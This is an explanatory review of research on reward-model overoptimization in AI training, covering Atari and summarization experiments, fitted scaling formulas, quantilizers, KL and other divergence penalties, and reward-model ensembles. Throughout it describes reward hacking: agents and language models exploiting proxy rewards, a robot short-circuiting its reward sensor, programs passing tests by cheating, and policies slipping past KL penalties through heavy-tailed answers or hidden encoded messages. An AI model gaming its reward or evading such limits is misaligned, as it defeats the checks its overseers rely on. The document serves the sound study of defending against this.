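In 2018, researchers who trained AI systems on learned rewards began publishing measurements of V during optimization. The first measurements came from video games, where the score can serve as the true goal and is easy to read.

### Frozen rewards in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. The agents maximized a reward model trained on comparisons between clips of play less than two seconds long. In most runs, a program made the comparisons from the hidden score, so the labels contained no human mistakes.

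Normally the reward model kept receiving new comparisons as the agent improved. In a further experiment, the researchers froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agents never did significantly better than the originals, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. During training, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

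According to the paper, this was partly a problem of timing. The reward model tracked the score well over a thousand steps of play but less closely over the 25 steps of a clip, and agents could exploit rewards that came slightly too early or too late. Comparisons also don't record how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 get the same label when compared with a clip worth 10.

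Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued, an agent that relied on a loophole soon produced clips of it, those clips got unfavourable labels, and the reward model learned to penalize the behaviour. The score still dropped temporarily in some of these runs, especially when the labels were noisy.

Human labellers caused a different problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalize death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring.

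### Summaries that people liked less

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in language models that wrote short summaries of Reddit posts. They trained several policies against one reward model and varied the strength of optimization by changing the penalty on KL divergence. Human labellers then compared each policy's summaries with summaries by the original posters.

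Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimization, labellers liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. One of the overoptimized policies had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the base policy, compared with 14 and 18 for the two policies behind the paper's main results.

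Some of the reward models' errors were easy to find. Most of the posts came from forums about relationships, where people often ask for advice. The researchers took good summaries of posts from another forum, where people tell embarrassing stories without asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the version with the added question higher about two-thirds of the time, while one with 6.7 billion parameters did so only a quarter of the time. Both models also undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it.

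Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048, to optimize ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with the reward models. ROUGE matched labellers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models, but in only 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback.

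The larger reward model's agreement with labellers also fell, from 70% to 62%. But the labellers' agreement with one another fell by about as much, from 71% to 60%, which suggests that the trained policy's summaries were harder to tell apart. Part of a collapse in correlation can therefore happen without the proxy getting worse relative to a human judge.

Neither the Atari paper nor the summarization paper cites Garrabrant's taxonomy, although it appeared before both. Ibarz and colleagues refer to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and to the collection of anecdotes from digital evolution. Stiennon and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on ROUGE and a 2019 paper on robots with learned rewards. Both groups had encountered overoptimization in practice and connected it with other practical reports.

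### A larger reward model in place of people

Stiennon and colleagues could trace only a few curves because they relied on human judges. Gao and colleagues needed many more curves to find a formula, so they replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model. It had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had built it for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They set aside a tenth of these pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

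The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions. The paper's sample answers to "What is full of holes but still holds water?" show how uneven the results are for a single question. With n = 10, the proxy picked a sensible-looking answer, a sponge, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a remark about tornadoes, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was the highest of those listed.

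### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues expressed their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves like a distance. With V as the average gold reward relative to the base policy, the fitted formulas are

V = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

V = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

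The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α measures how fast V rises at first, and β measures how fast further optimization reduces the gain.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. V peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, V peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, where d² is 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. V returns to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples.

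The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where V = βd. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, V peaks at 1.09 when d = 2.7, or about 7 nats, and returns to zero at about 55 nats. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of optimization. A version without this defect extrapolated much worse.

The term αd in the best-of-n formula follows from older mathematics. The highest of n normally distributed scores is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence is close to log n, so the proxy score rises almost in proportion to d. If the errors are also normal and independent of V, the shrinkage formula implies that V rises by a fixed fraction of that amount. The normal model does not explain the term −βd², which makes V fall.

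After settling on the best-of-n formula, the team tested it by fitting it to data up to n = 1,000, and the fits predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 well. This was a smaller extrapolation than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d increased by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, the team fitted the curve to the early part of each run and checked it against the later part, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

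They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. It looked nearly linear in d, but linear fits extrapolated poorly. The gold score was more predictable, which is awkward because real projects cannot observe it, whereas they can record the proxy score with no extra work.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models allowed more optimization before V fell. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, and only β shrank as the reward model grew. In the invented example, a small reduction in β, from 0.4 to 0.3, moves the peak from 7 to 28 nats and raises the value of V there from 1.09 to 1.59. A team can fit these trends to small reward models and use them to estimate the peak for a larger one.

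More data also helped, though less regularly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, regardless of model size. Four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons gave a prediction error of 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues suspected that the similar threshold for small and large reward models might be an artefact of their set-up, because other results inside OpenAI contradicted it.

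"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the same reward model. The researchers expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The paper suggests that training against a reward can resemble Bayesian updating, with the base policy as the prior, and that a larger model may provide a better prior without exploiting errors in the reward any more. The researchers did not test this idea, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

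### Penalties and fresh labels

Stiennon and colleagues had used a KL penalty to keep their policies close to the base policy. Gao and colleagues found that with a penalty, reinforcement learning reached a higher proxy score at any given KL divergence, but the gold score at that divergence did not measurably improve. A stronger penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, as stopping early would. They therefore switched the penalty off in their other experiments, but warned that its effect might depend heavily on their training settings.

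Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-n, but the two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. On that scale, reinforcement learning has a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but later reaches a higher peak gold score.

The formula also suggests a benefit from collecting fresh labels. Suppose a team divides a total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

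V = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The fresh labels therefore add βd log k. In the invented example, with d = 2.7 and β = 0.4, using two stages instead of one adds about 0.75. Adding more stages cannot increase the advantage indefinitely, because the formula fails for very short stages. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, but the calculation agrees with what Ibarz and colleagues had seen when labelling continued during training. Collecting fresh labels also resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep replacing the proxy, published two years after the Atari results.

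### Which mechanism made V fall

Gao and colleagues interpreted their curves with Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, beginning with regressional failure. Independent normal errors cannot make V fall, and an appendix shows that nearly the same holds for small bounded errors. A fall in V therefore means either that the errors had some other distribution or that another mechanism was involved.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) thought overoptimization was mainly extremal failure, because the policy moved towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. On this reading, regressional failure explains why the true score V rises more slowly than the proxy at first, and extremal failure explains most of β, the coefficient that makes V eventually fall. Causal failure would look much like regressional failure. They expected no adversarial failure because they considered their models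 too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

This is plausible, but the experiments do not distinguish between the mechanisms. The paper's main evidence is that β shrinks as reward models grow, which the researchers interpret as greater robustness to unfamiliar answers. Heavy-tailed noise could produce the same trend if larger models make fewer very large errors. The two explanations differ under very strong selection, where independent heavy-tailed errors return V to its starting level and extremal failure can push it lower. The fitted formulas eventually fall below zero, but only when extrapolated, and the best-of-n data end at 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues later found that the reward models they examined looked light-tailed, which favours the extremal explanation or errors that depend on V.

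The same failure can sometimes fit more than one category. The paper uses overlong answers as an example of both extremal and causal failure, since informativeness may cause both length and quality. Only an experiment that lengthened answers without adding information could show which description fits.

### The same shape without a separate reward model

Some newer methods train the language model directly on human comparisons and skip the reward model. They rely on a mathematical shortcut. If a policy maximizes a reward r minus λ times its KL divergence from the base policy, the probability it gives an answer is proportional to the base policy's probability times e^(r/λ). Solving for the reward gives

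r = λ log(π/π₀) + a constant,

where π and π₀ are the answer's probabilities under the trained policy and the base policy. The constant is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one compares two of them. Engineers can put this expression into the usual preference formula and adjust π until it predicts the human choices.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied these methods in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization in direct alignment algorithms* and also found that performance rises and then falls, according to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). This makes sense because the proxy is now inside the policy and still comes from a limited set of comparisons.

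### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how the gains depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026. They model the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of gold rewards with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given answer relevant with probability p. A policy may use M comparisons and move at most K nats from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain over the base policy is then at most

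σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The two terms inside the minimum come from separate arguments. A policy that stays within K nats of the base policy cannot gain more than σ√(2K), even with a perfect proxy. The second limit comes from the amount of data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about the other answers, so on average the policy cannot do better than picking the best of those 2pM.

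Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get reasonably close to this limit. They take about √(2M) answers and use the M comparisons to compare every pair. This ranks those answers, so the policy can choose the highest-ranked relevant one. The gain again grows as the square root of min(log M, K), but with a smaller constant.

More data therefore raises the data limit slowly. With p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, the limit is about 4.2σ. Doubling the number of comparisons raises it by only 4%, and using ten times as many raises it by 12%.

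The practical rule is to let K grow like log(pM). In the example this gives 8 nats, or best-of-n with n of about 8,000. Doubling the data adds log 2 to K, which means doubling n. But the rule is a better guide to how K should grow than to its value. In the same example, the upper limit stops rising at 8.7 nats, while the gain guaranteed by the ranking construction stops rising at 2 nats, or about 20 samples. A team also cannot directly observe p, a stylized measure of how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others.

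The theorem also does not predict overoptimization, because its proof uses an ideal proxy that equals the expected gold reward given the data. Optimizing such a proxy further cannot lower the expected gold reward. Using this expectation as the proxy is the same Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommended to decision analysts. In the model, raising K above log(pM) neither helps nor hurts. Overoptimization is a danger with real reward models because they are not ideal in this sense.

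Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected 300 comparisons on each of 1,000 prompts and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of them. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy achieved.

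A straight line in √(log M) fitted these peaks very well, explaining 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. It also fitted when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates KL-penalized reinforcement learning. When they added noise that reversed a third of the labels, the fit weakened to around 95%. The gold scores on individual prompts were not exactly normal, so the pattern does not seem to depend on normality.

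The data distinguish less well between √(log M) and plain log M, because the two are almost linear functions of each other between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Plain log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The experiments also did not test the rule for K, because the researchers picked the best n for each proxy after seeing the gold rewards. A direct test would set n from M in advance and measure how much of the peak gain it achieved.

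### Prediction and measurement compared

Of the results examined here, only Garrabrant's disc example described a rise and fall before anyone had measured one with a reward model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper came out after the summarization experiments but before Gao and colleagues fitted their formulas.

| Measured result | Stated in earlier theory? | Explanation since |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy overstates V | Yes, by Smith and Winkler in 2006 | None needed |
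| V rises, then falls | Yes, as a possibility, by Garrabrant in 2017 | Several candidates, including heavy tails, errors that depend on V, and the geometry of policies |
| The formula for V in terms of d | No | Selection among normal values explains the rise; the formula for the fall is only a fit |
| The location of the peak | No | Predictable for new reward-model sizes after fitting curves to others |
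| Little effect of policy size on the peak | No | An untested comparison with Bayesian updating |
| Very slow growth of the best gain with more data | No | The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived in 2026 |

Most of the numbers behind this table come from gold reward models, which are imperfect copies of human judgement, so the experiments measure how far one network's scores drift from another's. If both networks reward something that people do not want, such as a confident tone in a wrong answer, the gold score can keep rising while real quality falls. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models tend to share errors, so the gold score may well peak later than human approval would. Stiennon and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to judge the outputs, but their curve would not reveal a policy that had learned only to look helpful, as the simulated hand only seemed to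 grasp the ball.

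## Proposals to limit optimization: quantilizers, KL penalties and ensembles

A team can stop optimizing when V starts to fall only if it can measure V. Otherwise, it needs a way of optimizing that stays reasonably safe without that measurement. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one in *Quantilizers*, two years before Garrabrant's post. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal does not include avoiding a crash.

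### Picking at random from the top 1%

A quantilizer needs a proxy U, a fraction q and a base distribution P, such as the distribution of trades that competent human traders make. It ranks the possible actions by U, keeps the top ones that together have probability q under P, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to P. With q = 1, it imitates the traders. As q approaches zero, it chooses the trade with the highest U among those that the traders might make.

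Keeping only a share q of the probability multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, where c is never negative, and let Q be the quantilizer's distribution. Then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q)·Σ P(a)c(a),

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution. Suppose that one human trading plan in a million would cause a crash. With q = 0.01, the chance of a crash is at most one in 10,000. A maximizer would cause the crash every time if that plan happened to earn the most.

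The designer does not have to know which actions are harmful or how they cause harm. Taylor also proved that no other rule does better with so little information. If a rule made any action more than 1/q times as likely as before, all the harm might lie in that action, and the limit on expected harm would fail. A safe rule must therefore keep every action within this cap. A quantilizer achieves the highest U under the cap by raising the probabilities of the best actions to it and dropping the other actions.

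Demski and Garrabrant describe the same bound in terms of error. If U overestimates V by c on average under P, then it overestimates V by at most c/q on average for the actions a quantilizer picks.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average U | Largest possible overestimate | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.01 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

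The actual V may be much higher than the guarantee. But a designer who sees only U would think each reduction in q improved the results, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that this apparent improvement can continue until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Choosing q well requires an estimate of c, and they give no method for estimating c or for finding a trustworthy distribution.

### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

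Best-of-n sampling has almost the same guarantee as a quantilizer. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability under the base policy. The expected harm is therefore at most n times the base policy's. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 both limit expected harm to 100 times the base policy's, but the quantilizer gets a slightly higher average score (2.67 against 2.51 if scores follow a standard normal distribution).

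Taylor's theorem protects against harm only if that harm is very rare under the base policy. If the base policy gives a misleading answer 5% of the time, a bound that permits a hundredfold increase allows every selected answer to be misleading. The failures that Stiennon and colleagues saw in summaries were similarly common and mild, so the theorem would not have prevented them, though it is consistent with their results.

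The bound also applies only to a single selection by the quantilizer, not to a series of them. Suppose a trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and both are equally likely under the base distribution. Making either choice certain only doubles its probability. But over a million minutes, the program's trades could encode any million-bit message, including software that another computer reads and runs. The base distribution would almost never produce that message. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to sample and rank complete plans rather than individual trades.

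Quantilizing is easy for a single answer from a language model. A team could sample a thousand answers, score them all and choose at random from the best ten. It is much harder for an agent that acts for days, because each complete plan takes a lot of work to sample and evaluate. The LessWrong reference entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a comment in the newsletter of the research group Forethought says that how to train one is an open problem.

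### Choosing among corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum observed reward.

They first proved that the problem has no solution without further assumptions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each state's true reward is 1 minus its value in the first, but a different corruption makes the observed rewards identical. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart. The robot, for example, cannot rule out that the shower's reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and its average true rewards in them add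 up to 1. So any agent's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

Everitt and colleagues then assumed that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that high true rewards are common, and that the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Even so, agents that used Bayesian reasoning to infer the true reward could lose nearly as much as possible. Such an agent may have no way to tell a corrupt state from a good one, so it can settle permanently on a corrupt state.

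In this setting, an agent does better by choosing at random among states with high observed reward than by seeking the highest observed reward, which could leave it with a true reward of zero. For example, an environment might have 10,000 states, of which at most 100 are corrupt and at least 1,000 have a true reward of 0.9 or more. An agent that picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least 0.9 has at most about a 10% chance of picking a corrupt one, so its expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

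The paper makes clear that the result depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones. That may hold for many household tasks but may not for a hard programming problem with weak tests, where more programs could pass by cheating than by being correct. A program chosen at random from those that pass would then usually be one that cheats.

The paper's other remedy changes where the agent gets its information. If the robot can learn about the shower while it is somewhere else, for example by asking a person in the kitchen, the short circuit no longer affects all the evidence about the shower. Under suitable limits on corruption, this can completely solve the problem when faulty sensors cause it, whereas randomization only reduces the damage.

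### Three tests with human demonstrations

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked when the guarantee holds and whether it helps in practice. He wrote V as the sum of the explicit reward U and an implicit reward I, which covers everything the designer left out of U. The designer also supplies human demonstrations, whose average I is not much below zero. The idea is that a teacher who forgets to mention a requirement will usually still meet it when demonstrating the task.

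Taylor's guarantee covers an I that is never positive. Carey extended it to an I with a known upper limit, but positive values of I weaken the guarantee because they can offset negative ones in the average. Suppose half the demonstrations have I = +10 and half have I = −10. They look adequate on average, but the half with the higher U may be the half with I = −10. If I has no upper limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee, and imitation is the safest choice. If I has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

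Carey's experiments used three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies:

- In Mountain Car, the agent had to drive to a finish line but got its reward for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to move forwards but got its reward for leaning forwards.
- In Video Pinball, the agent got the game's score, although Carey did not want it to score by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

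The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human recordings. In all three tasks they did better on V than a reinforcement learning agent that maximized U. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, but those with a larger q were not much better than imitation, and in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse. The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong. The theory also did not predict where quantilization would help, because the only task with a guarantee was Video Pinball, where it did not beat imitation.

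Carey points out that the learned policies only approximated true quantilizers, and that they were trained on recordings without access to the distribution behind them. Small samples may have made the approximation worse, since keeping the top 10% of the 380 pinball recordings leaves 38 games to learn from.

He also mentions that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently rediscovered quantilization in 2017 for planning with a learned model of the world. Language-model developers now use a similar procedure, rejection sampling, in which they sample many answers, keep the highest-scoring ones and train the model on those. Repeating this weakens the bound, because each round starts from the last round's policy. Six rounds that each keep the top tenth can make an answer a million times as likely as it was at the start.

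### Where the KL penalty came from

The most common limit on optimization in RLHF has been the KL penalty, which subtracts λ times the KL divergence from the average U.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network on existing melodies and then improved it by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on rules of music theory. They also applied the method to strings of characters that represent molecules. The penalty was meant to preserve what the network had learned from data and keep its output varied, while the rewards improved the output's structure. They took the idea from KL control, a branch of optimal control theory.

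Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the KL penalty into RLHF for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They wrote that it encouraged varied output and kept the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. In tasks where people judged only the style of a text, they also used it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Keeping a policy where its reward model is valid is almost exactly what Garrabrant advised for extremal failure, and his advice included regularization. That advice was public by the end of 2017, and Taylor's paper was older. But Jaques and colleagues had published their method before Garrabrant's post, and Ziegler and colleagues built on that method. Most likely, engineers borrowed a tool from control theory, found that it also protected against a faulty reward model, and gave that protection as one of its purposes.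 The formal work on Goodhart's law later helped to explain when the tool works.

### How a heavy tail defeats the penalty

Quantilizers and KL penalties both keep a policy close to a trusted starting point, but they treat very rare answers differently. A quantilizer limits the factor by which any answer's probability can increase. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that factor over the new policy's answers, so a policy can make a very rare answer billions of times more likely with only a small penalty, provided it still gives that answer only occasionally.

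Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso used this in the theorem on KL penalties in their 2024 paper. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t³. One answer in a trillion then scores above 10,000. A new policy gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average score rises by about 100 or more, but its KL divergence is only

0.01·log(0.01/10⁻¹²) + 0.99·log 0.99 ≈ 0.22 nats,

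less than the 0.69 nats it takes to discard half of the base policy's answers. A policy that gives answers scoring above 100 million 0.01% of the time does even better. Its average score rises by about 10,000 or more, at a cost of less than 0.005 nats. Going further out in the tail makes the score as high as one likes and the divergence as small as one likes, so no value of λ prevents it.

If these scores come from heavy-tailed errors that are independent of V, the chosen answers have ordinary values of V, so the policy earns an enormous proxy score but is no better than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues showed that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, a weaker penalty can instead lead to an arbitrarily high V. Nothing like the example above can happen with normally distributed scores, because a KL divergence of 0.22 nats can raise their average by at most √0.44, or about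 0.66, standard deviations.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. An algorithm that learns from sampled answers would first have to come across a one-in-a-trillion answer. Kwa and colleagues therefore adapted a method that searches directly for high-scoring sequences of tokens, to examine parts of the tail that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. The reward models they tested were consistent with light tails. They warned that other sources of reward might not be, since heavy tails are common elsewhere.

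The theorem gave engineers a condition to check before relying on a KL penalty, which the anecdotes could not have provided. It does not explain why overoptimization occurred with the penalties already in use. Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty worked much like early stopping in their experiments, and training can stop too late even when the tails are light.

### Chi-squared and Rényi penalties

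In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) propose penalizing the chi-squared divergence, χ². This is the average, under the base policy, of the squared ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, minus 1. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes raising the probability of a rare answer by a large factor.

Their guarantee starts from the correlation r between U and V under the base policy. Measure both in standard deviations and write

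U = rV + √(1 − r²)·Z,

where Z is the part of U that is uncorrelated with V, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average Z by at most √χ². If the average U rises by g, the average V must therefore rise by at least

(g − √((1 − r²)·χ²))/r.

Suppose r is 0.9 and U is normal. For a policy that keeps the top fraction q of answers, χ² is 1/q − 1. Keeping the top half raises V by at least 0.40 standard deviations, and keeping the top tenth raises it by at least 0.50. For the top hundredth, the formula gives −1.9, so it no longer guarantees an increase in V, although V may still be rising.

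This holds whatever the shape of the error's tail, and even if the error depends on V. A team can estimate the correlation it uses by having people judge ordinary answers, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the tail is heavy. Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1 and U equals V except for one answer in a million, which U overrates by 1,000. The true correlation is about 0.71, but the correlation in a sample of 300 answers would almost certainly be perfect, and the team would believe that any amount of optimization was safe.

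For agents that act in several steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to visit counts instead of individual actions. Slightly different steering at each moment can put a driver on a road that the base policy never takes, and only the visit counts show how far apart the two policies are. Laidlaw and colleagues report that this penalty reduced reward hacking more than the usual KL penalty on actions in four realistic settings, including RLHF.

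In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to methods that train directly on comparisons. They added the ratio π/π₀ to the logarithm in the reward formula, which becomes λ(π/π₀ + log(π/π₀)) plus a constant. This change of about one line of code makes the method more cautious about answers that the data barely cover. They also proved a guarantee against overoptimization that the version with only the logarithm lacks.

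*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α. Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio of new to old probabilities as α grows without limit. Comparing a quantilizer with the policy from the last example, which gives one-in-a-trillion answers 1% of the time, shows how these measures differ.

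| Measure of change | Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1% weight on one-in-a-trillion answers |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| Rényi divergence, α = 2 | 4.6 | 18.4 |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The dangerous policy has changed far less than the quantilizer by KL divergence, but more by the other two measures. At its upper end, the family penalizes the same quantity that Taylor's quantilizer caps. After about ten years, researchers had thus returned to a limit close to the one they started with, now as a penalty that an engineer can add to a training algorithm.

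Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite when the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive θ. When θ is below 1, the tail is heavy, and limiting KL divergence no longer guarantees a finite average. Power laws fall more slowly than this for every θ, so the theorem does not cover the 1/t³ example. In experiments, higher-order penalties reduced proxy score inflation and kept the proxy score closer to the gold score than a KL penalty did.

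Some of these experiments made the rewards heavy-tailed on purpose, and others let the policy exploit rewards attached to particular tokens. Both are fair tests of the theory, but neither shows that ordinary reward models need the new penalty. Zhang and colleagues list reward-model scores among the sources of heavy tails and cite Kwa and colleagues, who found the opposite in the models they measured. The guarantee limits how far the proxy score can be inflated but does not ensure that V rises.

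### Several reward models instead of one

Another way to limit the damage is to use more than one proxy. Thomas and Uminsky recommended a slate of metrics because it is harder to game several at once. They cited the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including the quality of work and contributions to the community. They also advised against combining the metrics into a single score, which reinforcement learning normally requires.

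An ensemble applies this idea to reward models. A team trains several of them, usually on the same comparisons but from different random starting points, and combines their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two are cautious, because an answer that one model greatly overrates gains little or nothing unless the others also score it highly.

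Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a set-up similar to Gao and colleagues'. With best-of-n sampling, cautious ensembles almost eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. They always reduced overoptimization with reinforcement learning, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

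Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic about ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* They found that reward models that performed equally well on ordinary data could disagree sharply about the answers optimization produced. Ensembles helped, and they helped more when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of learning from text) than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member made the same mistake.

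The shrinkage formula for normal errors shows how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose V and each model's error have a variance of 1. With one reward model, V rises by 0.5 for each unit of U. Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.2, so V rises by 0.83. If half of each model's error variance is shared, averaging five models cuts the error variance only to 0.6, and V rises by 0.63. Even with infinitely many models, V would rise by no more than 0.67. Taking the lowest score instead of the average doesn't remove a shared error either. If the people who made the comparisons were too easily impressed by confident answers, every model trained on their choices may learn to reward confidence.

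This may partly explain why the two papers disagree. Coste and colleagues measured V with a gold reward model that had also supplied the original labels. An ensemble can correct the errors that come from learning those labels imperfectly, and such an experiment can detect only those errors.

Ensembles match the earlier advice about multiple metrics, but this is weak evidence that the advice influenced their use, because averaging several models was already a standard way to reduce errors in machine learning. The warning about correlation did come from the theory. Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that combining rewards fails if one trick raises them all, and Eisenstein and colleagues later observed this failure.

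### What developers report using

Reports that developers published in 2025 show a change in the reward itself. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. For tasks such as mathematics, DeepSeek rewarded the model using rules that checked the final answer. It avoided neural reward models at this stage because it had found that they could be prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would take extra resources. DeepSeek still used a KL penalty during training.

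Others removed the KL penalty. ByteDance's *DAPO* (2025) argued that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) reported that its policy moved far away regardless, and that the penalty did not justify the extra computing power needed to run a second copy of the model. DeepSeek took a middle position in its report on DeepSeek-V3.2 at the end of 2025, saying that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in some areas such as mathematics.

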